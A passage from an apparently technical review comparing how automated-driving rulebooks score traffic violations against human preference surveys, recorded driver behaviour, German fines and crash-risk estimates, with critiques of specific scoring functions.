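Changing what counts as a violation made a bigger difference. When Chang and colleagues required only the centre of the car, rather than the whole car, to stay on the correct side of the road, 69 preferences changed and agreement fell to 78.95%. The more lenient rule did worse even though annotators had excused at least one small crossing in Helou and colleagues' data. This may be because the rule gives a score of zero to a car that is almost halfway over the line.

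### A smaller survey with clearer disagreements

In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026) reported a later survey that also compared rule-based rankings with human choices. They showed 21 people seven pairs of short, simplified videos of traffic seen from above. Their software penalises each step at which the car overlaps an object or a walkway and adds up the penalties. It breaks ties first by how close the car ends to its target, then by path length.

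Of 146 votes, 124 (84.9%) matched the software's choice. The agreement varied by scenario.

| What the two drives differed in | Matching votes |
|---|---|
| Collision with a vehicle | 21 of 21 |
| Driving on a walkway | 21 of 21 |
| Length of the route | 19 of 21 |
| Reaching the target or stopping just short | 15 of 21 |
| Distance from the target at the end | 15 of 21 |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 20 of 21 |
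| Collision with a cyclist | 13 of 20 |

Pohl and colleagues think that the two target scenarios divided people because some preferred a simpler, straighter path. In the cyclist scenario, seven people chose the drive with the collision, probably because the cyclist was hard to see in the simplified picture. If so, the result reflects the drawing more than their values.

The survey provides no evidence on how to measure the size of a violation, because only one of the two drives had a penalty in each of the four scenarios with a violation. The penalties ranged from 71 to 160, but replacing them all with 1 would have given the same 124 matches. The result does support putting safety ahead of path length, since ranking by path length first matched only 45% of votes. Pohl and colleagues describe the study as evidence that the rankings are plausible, not as a broad validation. They suggest testing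 the size of the penalties with future scenarios that trade off violations against progress.

### What drivers do on the road

How people drive also shows what they accept. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) measures how far people deviate from two rules in Waymo's recordings of American traffic. For speed, a driver's score at each moment is the limit divided by the speed, or 1 if the driver is within the limit. For following distance, it is the actual distance divided by the distance the car would cover in 3 seconds, again capped at 1. The paper averages these scores over time, then over drivers and recordings.

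The average score was 0.967 for speed and 0.867 for distance. Drivers kept strictly to the speed limit in more than 60% of cases and to the 3-second distance in more than half. If just under 40% of the speed observations were violations, an average of 0.967 means those drivers were roughly 9% over the limit, or at about 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Almost all speed scores were above 0.75. Bogdoll and colleagues take this to mean that drivers rarely exceed the limit by more than 25%, but a score of 0.75 corresponds to a speed a third above the limit.

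The researchers left out vehicles below 80% of the speed limit because many were parked or stuck in traffic. Including them would have raised the speed average without any change in how people drove on clear roads. Some very low distance scores come from vehicles that the sensors wrongly recorded as overlapping.

The speed score's penalty also rises more slowly with speed than the crash research supports. In a 50 km/h zone, the shortfall from 1 is 0.09 at 55 km/h and 0.375 at 80, a ratio of 4.1, while even the lowest crash estimate gives a ratio of 10.8 per second. Because the penalty is concave, a planner that adds up the shortfall for each second would prefer 12 seconds at 80 km/h (4.5) to a minute at 56 (6.4). The score is useful for describing traffic, but using it as a planning cost would reward the more dangerous plan.

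Copying average behaviour is a doubtful goal. Kurenkov and colleagues point out that most accidents result from human error, so software shouldn't always follow human patterns. In three of their four collections, at least a quarter of the sideways gaps between vehicles and cyclists were under 1.5 metres, the legal minimum for overtaking in towns in Germany. As a share of all recorded road users, these violations came to 0.04% or less, because most vehicles never came near a cyclist.

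### Where harm, acceptance and the law diverge

The three standards differ most clearly when a driver slightly exceeds the speed limit. The law forbids 55 km/h in a 50 zone, many drivers do it, and crash estimates put the extra risk per kilometre at 21% to 49%. In German towns, the fine for driving 30 km/h over the limit is six times the fine for 5 km/h over, but the estimated extra crash risk per kilometre is 7 to 20 times as high. An engineer who copies the fines would therefore penalise severe speeding too little relative to its crash risk.

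German drivers who follow the usual rule of thumb leave a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h. That gap is only 1.8 seconds and would score 0.6 on Bogdoll and colleagues' measure, which is based on the 3-second rule. That rule is a recommended practice in the United States, not a statute. Neither the 1.8-second nor the 3-second gap comes from crash counts, so the longer one may be safer, but the score doesn't measure by how much.

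People and courts also care who caused a violation. In one of Chang and colleagues' scenarios, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The rulebook favoured swerving away to restore the clearance, but most annotators preferred the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suggest distinguishing violations the car causes from those others cause. German courts similarly excuse a driver whose following distance shrinks briefly because another car cuts in. The cause doesn't change the expected harm, because the pedestrian is just as close and the impact would be just as hard. A planner that stopped counting such shortfalls would match the annotators and the courts, but the clearance rule would no longer make it slow down for people who walk towards it.
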